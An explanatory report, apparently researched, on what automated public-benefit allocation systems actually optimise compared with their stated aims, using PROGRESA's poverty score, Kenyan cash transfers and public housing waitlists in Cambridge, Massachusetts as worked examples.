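# What automated public-benefit allocation systems optimise, compared with their stated aims

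## How a social aim becomes a rule a computer can apply

Automated public-benefit allocation systems use formulas, matching algorithms and predictive models to decide who receives housing, school places, cash, food aid or care from the state. A law, an agency or a policy document gives each programme a stated social aim, such as housing the families in greatest need. A computer cannot apply such an aim directly, so officials and their contractors first turn it into an operational rule, which is the formula, ranking, matching procedure or code that decides individual cases. The rule sometimes favours people other than those the aim describes.

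### Why governments ration benefits

Many benefits reach only some of the people who qualify. In the United States, federal rental assistance generally limits a household's rent to 30% of its income. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rental Assistance and Affordability* (2026) reports 4.8 million assisted households in 2023, compared with 19.14 million renters with very low incomes, or about one in four. The ratio is rough because some programmes also serve households with higher incomes, and some very poor households do not qualify, for example because of their immigration status or assets. Families who received a voucher had waited nearly two and a half years on average, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Funding Limitations Create Widespread Unmet Need for Rental Assistance*. That average excludes families who never reached the top of a waiting list.

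A government could let prices do the sorting instead. In 1977 the economist Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective*, compared a market price with an equal ration for everyone, and asked which comes closer to what people would buy if they all had the same income. The advantage of the price system in the model is

δ = V(ε) − B²p²V(λ)

where ε is a person's need for the good, λ is what an extra dollar is worth to that person, p is the market price, B is how sharply demand falls as the price rises, and V is the variance, or spread, across the population. The first term is the harm an equal ration does when needs differ. The second is the harm a price does when incomes differ. Rationing therefore wins where needs are similar and incomes unequal. The model ignores where the sales revenue goes, which Weitzman admits may matter more than anything else in it.

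An equal ration works for flour. A flat or a school place does not divide, so an agency that rejects the market has to choose between people. Three kinds of system make most of the choices in housing, schools and welfare:

- Waitlists and lotteries put applicants in order by date, by chance or by category, and offer each free place to the next person.
- Matching algorithms take applicants' ranked choices together with priorities (rules saying which applicants have the stronger claim to a place) and work out an assignment for everyone. Applicants' choices matter for match quality, meaning how well the particular flat or school suits the person who gets it.
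- Eligibility and risk scoring systems compute an answer or a number for each person. Agencies use it to grant, refuse, cut or investigate a claim.

### Need, expected benefit and entitlement

There are several reasonable ways to decide who should get a scarce resource. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) takes a list of them from the political philosopher Jon Elster. An institution can give the resource to whoever is worst off without it, as most American homelessness services try to do; to whoever will gain most from it, as battlefield medics do; or to whoever will end up best off, as some selective public schools do. Queues and lotteries use none of these criteria.

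Suppose an agency has one flat and three applicants. The invented scores below show, on a scale from 0 to 100, how secure each person's life would be a year from now.

| Applicant | Score without the flat | Score with the flat | Gain | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| Ben | 30 | 70 | 40 | 3 |
| Carla | 50 | 75 | 25 | 6 |

The stated aim of "helping people who need housing" fits at least three rules, which can each choose a different person. In this example, Ana, Ben and Carla apply for the same flat. Ana sleeps outdoors and has an illness that a flat alone will not cure. Ben lives in a shelter and could hold a job if he had an address. Carla shares an overcrowded flat with relatives and has waited longest. Ranking by need gives the flat to Ana, and ranking by time waited gives it to Carla. Ranking by expected benefit gives it to Ben, who would gain the most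 from it. This gain, the change in a person's outcome caused by receiving the benefit, is called the treatment effect.

Entitlement programmes do not compare applicants. The Congressional Research Service's *Entitlements and Appropriated Entitlements in the Federal Budget Process* (2012) defines entitlements as programmes that must pay anyone who meets the legal criteria, and notes that anyone not paid in full may have legal recourse. If flats were an entitlement and Ana, Ben and Carla all met the criteria, the agency would owe each of them one. The characteristic failure in such a programme is wrongful exclusion, which means refusing, cutting or stopping a benefit for someone entitled to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Income Eligibility and Rent in HUD Rental Assistance Programs* (2015) explains that American housing assistance is not an entitlement, so eligible families generally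 join a waiting list.

Real data also show that the households in greatest need can differ from those that would benefit most. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied a charity's cash transfers in rural Kenya and predicted how poor each household would be without the money and how much the money would help. In their 2022 draft, which covered 4,749 eligible households, the poorest half consumed 45% less per person than the half that stood to gain most, but the transfer's effect on consumption was 64% larger in the high-gain half. In the published version, they conclude that choosing by poverty alone makes sense under standard welfare criteria only if the planner has extremely redistributive preferences. These results come from one programme in one region, and the draft reports some sign that poorer households gained more on an index of food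 security.

Agencies still mostly rank people by need or risk, partly because of limited data. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that real datasets can be too limited to predict who will benefit, while risk is easier to predict. In simulations with a more accurate predictor of benefit, ranking by benefit gave better results unless policymakers cared very strongly about helping high-risk people regardless of the gain. Agencies are unlikely to have a predictor that accurate.

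### What "optimise" means for a system that maximises nothing

A waitlist sorts names by date. A benefits calculator adds up a household's income and compares the total with a limit. Neither is programmed to maximise a quantity, so saying that such a system "optimises" a goal usually means that its decisions match those that would best achieve that goal. The goal is then the system's implied objective, whether or not anyone intended it.

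The idea has a long history in economics. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1976) used the freeway routes that the California Division of Highways had picked to infer a criterion that the agency behaved "as if" it were following.

The same reasoning applies to the flat. If the agency chooses Ana over Ben, it gives up a gain of 40 for a gain of 20. That is the better choice only if each point of gain counts at least twice as much for Ana as for Ben. Economists call this relative importance a welfare weight. Choosing Ben is consistent with equal weights, but also with a weight on Ana that is one and a half times as high. A single decision therefore rules out some goals but is consistent with many others. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) makes this point about whole rankings. A policy may put poor people first because it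 gives their gains more weight or because they benefit more, and an observer needs estimates of the treatment effects to tell which. The three economists had such estimates for Mexico's PROGRESA programme.

An implied objective therefore describes decisions but does not reveal the motives behind them. It can result from a clerk's typing error as easily as from a minister's preference.

### The steps from aim to decision

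The first step is targeting, which means deciding who should get priority for the benefit. National law often leaves much of this decision open. The Congressional Research Service's *The Use of Discretionary Authority in the Housing Choice Voucher Program* found that 96% of a representative sample of local housing authorities ranked families by local preferences, compared with about 59% in 2000. These preferences are categories of family that the authority moves up the waiting list. Two towns can therefore run the same federal programme for the same stated purpose but house different people. This step usually loses part of a mixed aim, because an aim can mention families, disabled people and local workers together, but a list has to put one of them first.

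The next step is to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the need the policy is meant to address. Caseworkers cannot check poverty or vulnerability as directly as they can check a date of birth. Many cash programmes in poorer countries use a proxy means test, which predicts a household's poverty from a short survey. Homelessness services have used a questionnaire score called the VI-SPDAT to measure vulnerability, although Das notes concerns about its validity. People whose hardship the questions do not capture rank lower. Proxies based on self-reported answers also give applicants a reason to misstate their circumstances.

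Scores determine who receives a benefit only after someone adds a ranking or a cutoff. Moon and Guha (2026) distinguish two basic designs in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Strict ranking serves everyone in the top category, then the next, until the resource runs out. Weighted shares give every category a fixed portion. If 100 flats are available for 60 people in a top category, 80 in a middle one and 200 in a bottom one, strict ranking houses all 60, gives people in the middle category a 50% chance and leaves those in the bottom category with none. Shares of 50, 30 and 20 flats give people in the three categories chances of about 83%, 38% and 10%. Both designs use the same scores, but only strict ranking makes the relative gaps between groups grow without limit as flats become scarcer.

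Cutoffs can also be arbitrary. *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (2022) points out that the cut scores then in use for homeless services were not based on how much each service helped or how fast people and vacancies arrived. If a programme has several kinds of place, someone must also set their precedence, the order in which the system fills them.

The law can then change when programmers turn it into code. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Citron argued that programmers "inevitably alter established rules" when they embed them in software, in ways that courts and the public cannot review. This happens even in areas such as tax and family benefits, where the law defines its terms well and expects little human judgement. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legislation, found that the language of statutes is so far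 from ordinary programming languages that discrepancies creep in. The Catala language puts the legal text and the code side by side so that lawyers and programmers can work on them together. This helps, but *CUTECat* (2024), which describes a testing tool for the language, acknowledges that any translation of law into code is a legal interpretation and may be wrong.

Some American states are now trying AI for this work. Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that one state described its system as having "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If that is accurate, a lawyer checking the system may have no line of code to compare with the statute.

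Last, somebody sets the target by which a legislature or a higher level of government judges the agency, such as a processing time, an error rate or a sum saved. Missing a target can cost money. Colorado repaid $9.4 million to the US Department of Agriculture in 2008 over processing errors in SNAP, the federal food aid programme, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). Colorado's county workers could face 80 screens for one moderately complex application, which made errors likely. Any such target also leaves something out. For example, an agency that pays a penalty for overpayments, but none for turning away eligible people, can improve its figures by demanding more paperwork.

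### Choices that precede the rule

All five steps take for granted a certain amount of data, a certain number of places and some idea of what a good result is. Recent formal work treats these as decisions too. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, define the best result that any targeting rule can reach as

V*(D, u, α) = max over π of E[u(y, π(x))], subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α

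Here x is what the agency knows about a person, y is the outcome it cares about, and π(x) is the probability that the rule gives that person the benefit. E is the average over the population, D is the data, u is the formula that scores results, and α is the share of people the programme can serve. Most research holds D, u and α fixed and looks for the best π. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues let the planner spend money on changing those three. For a given budget, the best design is generally one where the last dollar spent on data raises welfare as much as the last dollar spent on places in the programme, because otherwise the planner could raise welfare by moving money from one to the other.

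They tested this on a simulated cash programme, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. Collecting the data for a proxy means test cost $13 per household and each transfer was worth $100, both adjusted for local prices. The programme initially had data on 20% of households and gave transfers to 5%. For a planner trying to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, this mix was about right, and both data collection and the number of transfers should expand as the budget grows.

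Then they changed only u, so that the formula gave more credit for money that went to poorer households. With the setting they used, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much as another. The starting mix was no longer the best one, because the planner could do better at the same cost by surveying more households and paying fewer, and should spend much of any initial budget on data. Both formulas express the aim of helping the poor, and an official could easily pick either without much thought.

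At the starting point, larger payments to fewer households also did more good. In a second setting, which used German records of job seekers, most of the gain from better prediction came from data on a person's past dealings with the employment agency, and other data added little. The German costs were assumed, and the Ethiopian programme was hypothetical. The method also requires a planner to specify u, which most stated aims do not do.

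### Kinds of evidence

Researchers, courts and journalists have five main ways to find out what a system favours. They can estimate a model from people's choices and use it to simulate other priority systems, as *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Affordable Housing* does with applicants' decisions on the public housing waitlist in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Such a model can predict who would get housing under an untried rule, but only as well as it captures how people choose. Researchers who have the real applications and know the algorithm can re-run it under other rules and count exactly who would have won or lost a place, provided that people would have applied in the same way. Official auditors can open case files and establish how often an agency broke its own rules, within the sample and the question they chose. Court records can show how a system worked inside, because witnesses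 testify under oath; *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) draws on testimony from a 2016 federal trial in Arkansas in its account of faulty rules in benefits software. A lawsuit proves what happened to its plaintiffs but is weaker evidence of how common the problem was. Journalists who obtain an agency's data can reveal that scores or outcomes differ between groups, though they often lack the information on need or treatment effects that would explain the difference.

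## Mexico's PROGRESA: recovering the values implied by a poverty score

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid cash to poor rural families if their children attended school and the family visited health clinics. The payments averaged 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. The aims stated in its policy documents were to relieve poverty and to improve the health and education of poor children. The government introduced the payments in randomly chosen villages first, so economists can estimate how much different kinds of family gained and compare those gains with the programme's ranking of the families.

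### How PROGRESA scored households

Mexico's previous anti-poverty programme responded to requests from communities, which left it open to local political influence. PROGRESA's staff in Mexico City wanted a more objective method. They used census data to pick poor localities and then surveyed every household there. Skoufias, Davis and de la Vega (2001), in *Targeting the Poor in Mexico*, describe how the staff turned the answers into a list of recipients:

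1. They added up each household's income, left out anything earned by children aged 8 to 18, and divided the rest by the number of members. Children's earnings did not count because a family would lose them if the children went to school.
2. They labelled a household poor if the result was below 320 pesos per person a month, the cost of a standard basket of food.
3. In each region they ran a discriminant analysis, a technique that finds the combination of traits that best separates two labelled groups. The traits included household structure, indigenous language, occupation and housing materials. The resulting poverty score, and not income alone, decided who qualified.
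4. They presented the list to a community assembly for review.

The assemblies removed very few households. Of almost 341,000 selected, the programme dropped 423 because of a dispute. Skoufias and colleagues had no figures on households that the assemblies added.

The proxy therefore determined nearly all the decisions, and it had its own biases. Measuring income per person assumes that a family of eight needs twice as much as a family of four, although both need only one roof and one stove. When Skoufias and colleagues allowed for these shared costs in simulations, many large families no longer qualified. The score also tended to miss older people who lived without children. PROGRESA later added elderly poor households in a process called "densification". Skoufias and colleagues estimated that this cut the share of poor households left out from 19% to 5%.

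The same evaluation found that PROGRESA reduced the depth of poverty more than the other practical schemes compared, but its advantage over paying everyone in the selected localities was small. The score classed 78% of households in the evaluation villages as poor, so few were excluded.

### From a ranking to a set of weights

None of the four steps uses information about who would gain most from the money. The ranking still puts some families' gains ahead of others', and Björkegren and colleagues developed a method to find the values that would justify it. They write the gain in social welfare from paying household i as

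ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (Σⱼ bⱼΔvᵢⱼ + a)

The welfare weight w depends on the household's traits, x. The term Δvᵢⱼ is the payment's effect on outcome j, such as consumption, and bⱼ is the value of that outcome. The base value a is what the payment is worth regardless of its effect on the measured outcomes.

The estimates of Δv come from the staggered start. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 entered the programme in summer 1998 and 186 waited until 2000. A survey in November 1999 recorded three outcomes in both groups: consumption per person, sick days among children up to age 5, and school days missed by children aged 6 to 16. For each outcome the economists fitted a regression of the form

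v = c₀ + c₁h + (d₀ + d₁h)T + e

where h is a list of household traits, T is 1 in villages that had the programme and 0 in the others, e is an error, and the regression estimates the c and d terms. The predicted effect on a household is d₀ + d₁h, which is a common effect plus an adjustment for its traits. On average the payments raised consumption by about 16% and reduced sick days by 0.165 per child. They hardly changed school attendance.

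The next stage takes these predicted effects as given and looks for the weights that best explain how the poverty score ranked 7,767 households. For each household, the model computes the probability that it would come ahead of everyone below it:

Pᵢ = exp(ΔSᵢ) / Σₖ exp(ΔSₖ)

The sum covers household i and every household ranked below it. Multiplying the probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole ranking, and a computer searches for the values of w and b that maximise it. The model fixes a at 1, so each b expresses an outcome's value relative to the payment. Using probabilities allows for random errors in the ranking.

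An invented example with no random errors shows how a household can rank high and still have a low welfare weight. Suppose b for consumption is 6 and a is 1, and the payment would raise log consumption by 0.30 in an indigenous household and by 0.10 in a non-indigenous one. Before welfare weights are applied, the payment is worth 6 × 0.30 + 1 = 2.8 in the indigenous household and 6 × 0.10 + 1 = 1.6 in the other. If the score ranks the indigenous household higher, its weight must be more than 0.57 times the other's (1.6 ÷ 2.8). The ranking is therefore compatible with favouring the indigenous household, treating the two equally or disfavouring it.

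Comparing more households narrows the range of possible weights. Suppose another non-indigenous household would gain 0.25, which makes its payment worth 2.5, and the score ranks it above the other two. The indigenous household's weight must then be less than 0.89 (2.5 ÷ 2.8) times that of its neighbours, so its gains count for less even though it ranks above one of them.

### The weights behind the 1999 score

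Björkegren and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. The table shows their estimates on a logarithmic scale, where zero is neutral and a negative number means lower priority or a lower weight. The column for residents comes from a 2023 survey in which 429 people in Mexico were asked how they would divide money between different households.

| Trait | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 score | Implied weight, 2003 score | Residents' stated weight |
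|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Income (log) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Each extra household member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

The 1999 score gave indigenous households much higher priority than others with the same income, size, education and age of household head. Indigenous households also gained much more from the programme, especially in consumption. Once the model accounts for these larger gains, the implied weight on a gain to an indigenous household is about a sixth lower than on the same gain to a similar non-indigenous one. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) point out in *The hidden values in government policy decisions* that a critic who looked only at the ranking could have accused the programme of ethnic favouritism. The other implied weights are closer to what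 the ranking suggests, since poorer, larger and less educated households ranked higher and their gains also counted for more.

The government changed the score in 2003 to give more priority to older people and smaller households. This moved the implied weight on indigenous households almost to the value that residents gave twenty years later. The original score had weighted these households less heavily than residents would, according to the 2025 article's estimates and the 2026 summary, although one sentence in the article mistakenly states the reverse. The 2003 score still gave households with an educated head a much lower weight than residents did. Nobody had these estimates in 2003, so the closer match on indigenous households was not a deliberate correction.

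The method also produces weights on outcomes. By its estimates, 55% of the programme's average implied value comes from the transfer itself, about 45% from higher consumption, and less than 1% from better child health and schooling. The base value of the transfer is equivalent to 23.1 pesos of extra consumption per person a month, compared with an average payment of 33.9 pesos.

The tiny share for health and schooling is consistent with officials caring about children, as the stated aim implies. Families choose how to use the money, so for these outcomes b measures only how much more weight the ranking gives them than parents do. Any value that officials and parents share is counted in the base value. The estimate for missed school days is −0.48, with a 95% interval from −1.33 to −0.03, which suggests some extra concern for attendance. Attendance contributes almost nothing to the total because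 the payments barely changed it. Multiplying 0.48 by a reduction of 0.005 days gives about 0.002, compared with a base value of 1. The estimate for sick days is close to zero and imprecise.

Consumption has a large positive weight, so the ranking places more importance on it than families do. Economists call this paternalism. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the designers may have worried that parents were spending too little on their children. Residents surveyed also supported some paternalism, but put more weight on children's health than the programme did.

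### How other goals would have changed the ranking

The same estimates can also be used to derive a ranking from a set of values. If every household's gains had counted equally, the priority for indigenous households would have been 1.99 instead of 0.61, and they would have ranked far higher than they did under PROGRESA.

Björkegren and colleagues also kept the implied welfare weights from 1999 and ranked households by one outcome at a time. Counting only consumption raises the priority for indigenous households to 2.37 and moves poorer families further up the ranking. Counting only schooling lowers that priority to −0.11 and moves richer and smaller families ahead of poorer and larger ones. Counting only health also favours richer families, and it barely favours or disfavours indigenous households.

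These large changes in who receives the money produce modest changes in average results. Compared with the actual programme, and for the same number of recipients, the schooling ranking would reduce missed school from 0.169 to 0.146 days per child a month, and the consumption ranking would raise average consumption by less than 2%. A minister could therefore defend different lists of recipients by pointing to similar averages, even though the choice of list would matter to the families who lost their place.

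### Poverty and gains in rural Kenya

In PROGRESA's villages, poorer households tended to have larger percentage gains in consumption. In the Kenyan cash programme that Haushofer and colleagues studied, there was a sharper conflict between helping the poorest households and helping those that would gain most. The charity GiveDirectly, which one of the researchers co-founded, paid about $1,000 each to households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages. The researchers predicted each household's poverty and gain from 16 traits using random forests, algorithms that repeatedly split households into groups by those traits.

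Household size was by far the best predictor of both poverty and gain. Larger households were less poor per person and gained more in total, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. The poorest households were more likely to have a young or old head. Choosing whether to prioritise the poorest households or those that would gain most therefore also meant choosing which stage of life to support.

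To compare the two, the researchers used a formula for social welfare,

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α

where y is consumption per person and a higher α makes gains to poor people count for more. The highest setting they tried, 0.015, matches a person who would accept a certain $33 instead of a coin toss for $100 or nothing. In the 2022 draft, a planner with preferences that strong would still choose 64% of recipients from outside the poorest half when consumption was the outcome.

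This result depends on measuring gains in money for the whole household. Björkegren and colleagues used the logarithm of consumption per person, which measures proportional gains. Suppose a payment raises one household's consumption from 500 to 600 pesos and another's from 1,500 to 1,650. The poorer household gains more in percentage terms (20% compared with 10%) but less in pesos (100 compared with 150). The two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether poor people gain more, partly because they measure gains differently.

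Haushofer and colleagues also warn that choosing recipients by gain could deepen inequality. Households headed by widows, and those with few working-age adults, gained less financially from the cash. Selecting for the largest gains would often exclude them, even if larger or longer-lasting support would have helped. Poverty is still a useful way to choose recipients. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, ranking people by risk generally did better than choosing them at random.

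### How far to trust an implied value

The negative weight on indigenous households is less certain than its 95% interval, from −0.23 to −0.04, suggests, because the interval covers sampling error but not the choice of model. The weight became positive when Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, and also when they used only the list of who qualified instead of the full ranking. In both cases it was still smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would imply. There is good evidence that larger gains explain much of the priority for indigenous households, and weaker evidence that the score disfavoured them.

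Errors in the predicted gains are another possible problem. The main PROGRESA estimates use ordinary regression, which in the Kenyan study predicted gains more than twice as large as the actual gains of the households it selected. Björkegren and colleagues repeated their analysis with causal forests, a type of random forest designed to estimate treatment effects, and separately corrected for measurement error. The results were similar both times, so these errors probably do not explain the main finding.

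The method also needs an exclusion restriction, meaning at least one trait that affects how much a household gains but not how much the policymaker cares about it. Otherwise welfare weights alone could explain any ranking, and researchers could not distinguish a preference for indigenous families from a preference for large gains. Björkegren and colleagues used detailed household composition for this purpose, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 or of men over 55. They argue that officials were unlikely to value a child's welfare differently because of the mix of men and women at home.

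That is plausible for gender but less certain for age, since a household with several elderly members may be needy in ways that the survey missed. If officials cared about that hidden need, their concern could appear in the model as an interest in consumption. The economists acknowledge this problem, but almost all their results kept the same pattern when they tried other sets of traits. They also suggest that a user who cannot defend the restriction should fix some of the values in advance, for example by assuming that everyone counts equally, and estimate only the rest. The elderly people whom the original score missed are mostly outside the analysis anyway, because it covers only households with both a child aged 5 or under and one aged 6 to 16.

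Unmeasured outcomes can also distort the weights, because the model assumes that the programme does not affect them or that the policy does not value them. Other research found that PROGRESA families invested some of their transfers, which could raise their living standards later. If indigenous families invested less than others, the model would overstate their relative gain and underestimate their welfare weight. If they invested more, the true weight would be even lower than the estimate. Björkegren and colleagues reply that analysts can add outcomes and check whether the results change. They chose their three outcomes because policy documents emphasised them and earlier studies had found the most reliable effects on them. Families also shared some of the money with neighbours, and the experiment could not show whether some kinds of household shared more than others.

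The hardest part is telling an implied value from a mistake. The model treats mistakes as random noise, so a systematic mistake appears in the results as a preference. For example, the 1999 score implies a higher weight on larger families. Officials may have wanted that, but the staff had divided income by the number of household members without allowing for shared costs, which would push large families up the ranking even if nobody meant to favour them.

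Björkegren and colleagues accept that officials may have had different beliefs about who would gain. They describe the weights as values consistent with the policy, and argue that officials who dislike those values can change the rule. This reasonably defends the method as an audit, because a family's place on the list is the same whether it results from a preference or an error. The argument does not support accusing PROGRESA's designers of bias, since they built the score to predict which households lived on less than 320 pesos per person, before anyone had measured the payments' effects.

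## Cambridge, Massachusetts: what a public housing waitlist selects for

PROGRESA's staff surveyed the households in poor villages and drew up the list of recipients themselves. An American public housing authority leaves part of the selection to the applicants, who decide whether to apply, which buildings to wait for and when to give up. The waitlist's rules influence those decisions, and therefore who gets the flats.

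Governments usually want these rules to support the people in greatest housing need and to give applicants more choice. *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation*, by Arnosti and Shi, cites a British government document that lists both as outcomes of allocation policy. Supporting the neediest depends on targeting, and choice improves match quality, but a rule that does well on one of these measures can do badly on the other.

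### Choice and priority in American cities

About 1.2 million American households live in public housing, and they can stay as long as they keep to the lease. Local housing authorities set the rules for filling vacancies. *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design* (Waldinger, 2019) compares the rules of 24 authorities. The authorities generally sort applicants by priority group and then by application date, and put people who live or work locally ahead of other applicants. They also generally remove people who refuse an offer without good cause, although some allow one or two refusals.

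The authorities differ in whether applicants can choose a development (a particular building or complex) and whether richer or poorer applicants go first. The table shows six of them.

| Authority | Choice of development | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Limited | Some working or better-off households and some poorer ones |
| Miami | None | No ranking by income or need |
| Los Angeles | None | Working or self-supporting households |
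| Cambridge | Limited | No ranking by income or need |
| Seattle | Limited | The poorest households |
| Minneapolis | None | Households that are very poor or in urgent need |

Applicants in New York can wait for a development they prefer. In Miami, the housing authority offers applicants the first flat that becomes free anywhere in the city, and they must accept it or leave the list.

### Waiting time as a price

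Between 2010 and 2014, a family applying for public housing in Cambridge chose up to three developments. When the family neared the top of one list, the housing authority sent a letter giving the family's position on each and asking it to choose one. The family later received a single offer. If it refused, it came off the list and could not reapply for a year.

Rent depends on income and not on the building, so nobody pays more money to live in a popular development. People pay in time instead. Average waits in Cambridge ranged from about 1.6 years to 3.75 years. In Waldinger's model, the value to household i of moving into development j after t years is

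e^(−ρt) × (vᵢⱼ − vᵢ₀) / ρ

where vᵢⱼ is how well off the household would be in that development each year, vᵢ₀ is how well off it is without public housing, and ρ is how quickly it discounts the future.

Households with better alternatives can wait longer for a development they prefer. Suppose one development would improve a family's life by the equivalent of $10,000 a year and another by $9,000. If the family discounts the future by 3% a year, roughly the rate that Waldinger estimated, it will wait up to about three and a half years longer for the better one. Suppose a second family likes the two developments just as much, but already lives somewhere $6,000 a year better. Its gains are $4,000 and $3,000, and it will wait more than nine years longer for the better one. Both families would gain an extra $1,000 a year from the better development, but the second loses less by staying where it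 is while it waits.

The letters show that the expected wait affects which development applicants choose. Families who had picked the same developments but applied on different dates received different list positions, and they tended to choose a development where they were nearer the top. Waldinger estimates that a 1% longer expected wait made a family about 4% less likely to choose a development, though this figure is imprecise.

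Because waiting times fluctuate, two families with identical tastes may choose different developments if one of them got its letter when a list happened to be long. Chicago Booth's *How to Allocate Subsidized Housing More Efficiently* describes a model in which these fluctuations misallocate homes and a simple randomised assignment policy reduces the problem.

### Two flats and four applicants

An authority that doesn't let applicants choose where to live removes this trade-off. Applicants can then show how much they want housing only by accepting or refusing what they are offered. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and a fourth applicant, Dev, compete for two flats, one in the north of the city and one in the south. Ana sleeps outdoors and Ben lives in a shelter, so both would take either flat. Ana prefers the north and Ben the south. Carla and Dev live with relatives. Carla would move only to the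 north, and Dev only to the south. The authority calls the four in random order.

If the authority allows choice, each person can take any remaining flat. Across the 24 possible orders, Ana and Ben each have a 54% chance of getting a flat, and Carla and Dev each have a 46% chance. A flat goes to someone who prefers it 92% of the time.

Without choice, the authority fills the northern flat first and strikes off anyone who refuses an offer. Dev, if first on the list, refuses the northern flat and loses the chance of the southern one. Ben accepts the northern flat despite preferring the south, because he might otherwise get nothing. Ana and Ben now each have a 67% chance of a flat, and Carla and Dev each have a 33% chance. The share of flats that go to someone who prefers them falls to 67%.

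Denying applicants a choice therefore helps the two people with the worst alternatives, but makes matches worse. It helps them only because Carla and Dev are willing to turn down offers. If all four were desperate, it would worsen matches without improving targeting.

### Why a lottery and a waitlist can have the same result

Arnosti and Shi proved that a housing authority can replace a waitlist with a lottery without making any difference. In their model, new applicants arrive and a new development opens each period. Each applicant has a separate value for each development and an outside option, the value of living where they would otherwise live. In every period an applicant stays eligible with probability δ. Otherwise a life event, such as marriage or a job in another city, ends their need for a flat. The authority cannot see anyone's outside option and treats all applicants alike.

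One paper compared a separate lottery for each development with a waitlist on which people who refuse an offer lose their place. In equilibrium, the two systems give each applicant the same chance of getting a flat, the same expected time in the system and the same prospects of a good match.

Anyone who turns down an offer or a winning ticket starts again with the same prospects as a newcomer. Applicants deciding whether to accept a flat therefore have to consider their chance of getting another before a life event makes them leave. If the queue takes K periods, that chance is δ^K, where δ is the chance that an applicant remains for another period. If 10% of applicants leave each year and the queue takes five years, it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A yearly lottery with a 16% chance of winning also gives an applicant a 59% chance of winning before they leave. Both systems allocate the same flats among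 the same people, so their odds settle at the same level.

When applicants have little chance of getting a home under either system, they accept almost anything. *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Affordable Housing* reports that recent New York lotteries had odds of one in 592. According to Columbia Business School, a senior city housing official told councillors in 2016 that many users ticked a box to "apply to everything", including homes for older people when they were not old themselves. *How (Not) to Allocate Affordable Housing* (Arnosti and Shi, 2019) argues that New York's lotteries and the waitlist in Providence, Rhode Island, should lead to similar outcomes, with tenants often living far from their family or workplace.

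A common lottery gives each applicant one number that counts for every development. People with good numbers can choose any flat, so they wait for one that suits them, while those with bad numbers cannot improve their odds by applying everywhere. Arnosti and Shi show that applicants who get a flat this way are better matched, on average, than under separate lotteries or a waitlist that penalises refusal. If people stay eligible for a long time, the matches are close to the best possible under any system that treats applicants alike.

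A waitlist on which people keep their place after refusing a home has the same result as a common lottery, provided that taking part is almost no burden to applicants. In Amsterdam, where roughly 40% of the population relies on public housing (according to the University of Minnesota's *Evening the Odds*), applicants keep their place until they get a home they find suitable.

### When targeting matters more than a good match

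A common lottery targets need poorly because it picks people at random, so someone with a tolerable home gets a flat about as often as someone without one. Under separate lotteries, people with worse alternatives enter more often and win more often. Arnosti and Shi show that when many applicants have low need, switching between any two systems that treat applicants alike can improve matching only by worsening targeting. If every applicant is in great need and applies for everything, a common lottery does better than separate ones on both matching and targeting.

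Whether a housing authority should favour better matches or better targeting depends on how badly off the neediest applicants are. Suppose better matches are worth $100 a month to each of ten tenants, or $1,000 a month in total. Better targeting does more good only if the people it brings in gain over $1,000 a month more, in total, than those they replace. That can happen if a few applicants are far worse off than everyone else, which statisticians call a heavy tail. Arnosti and Shi find that the authority should then make applying burdensome enough that only the neediest apply. If extreme need is rarer (a light tail), better matches do more good.

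These results apply to housing authorities that cannot observe applicants' need. Most can observe some of it, and Arnosti and Shi (2019) suggest giving applicants more choice while using observable characteristics to reach those most in need. Whether this would work depends on how much applicants' tastes and alternatives differ, which cannot be determined from theory.

### What Cambridge's applicants revealed

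Waldinger measured these differences using the records of 1,726 households that applied for two- and three-bedroom family flats in Cambridge between 2010 and 2014, when thirteen developments were open to them. Only about one in four eligible households applied, but there were still about five applicants for every vacancy. Applicants had an average income of $18,477, compared with $42,219 for all eligible households, so much of the selection happened before anyone joined the list.

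The model divides a household's gain from moving into a development into two parts:

vᵢⱼ − vᵢ₀ = [u₁(0.7yᵢ) − v₀(yᵢ + ηᵢ)] + u₂(hᵢⱼ)

The part in brackets is the value of assistance, which is the same for every development. It compares living in public housing on the 70% of income, y, that remains after rent with living elsewhere on income plus hidden resources, η, such as a relative with a spare room. The last term, the match value, depends on how much the household likes that development, h. The functions u₁, u₂ and v₀ convert money and housing into well-being.

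Different decisions provide information about different terms. If poor households apply more often than richer ones, they value assistance more. A household that picks only developments with short waits is probably desperate, while one that picks a single popular development probably has somewhere tolerable to live. Responses to the letters show how patient people are. A computer then searches for the values of the terms that best reproduce these patterns.

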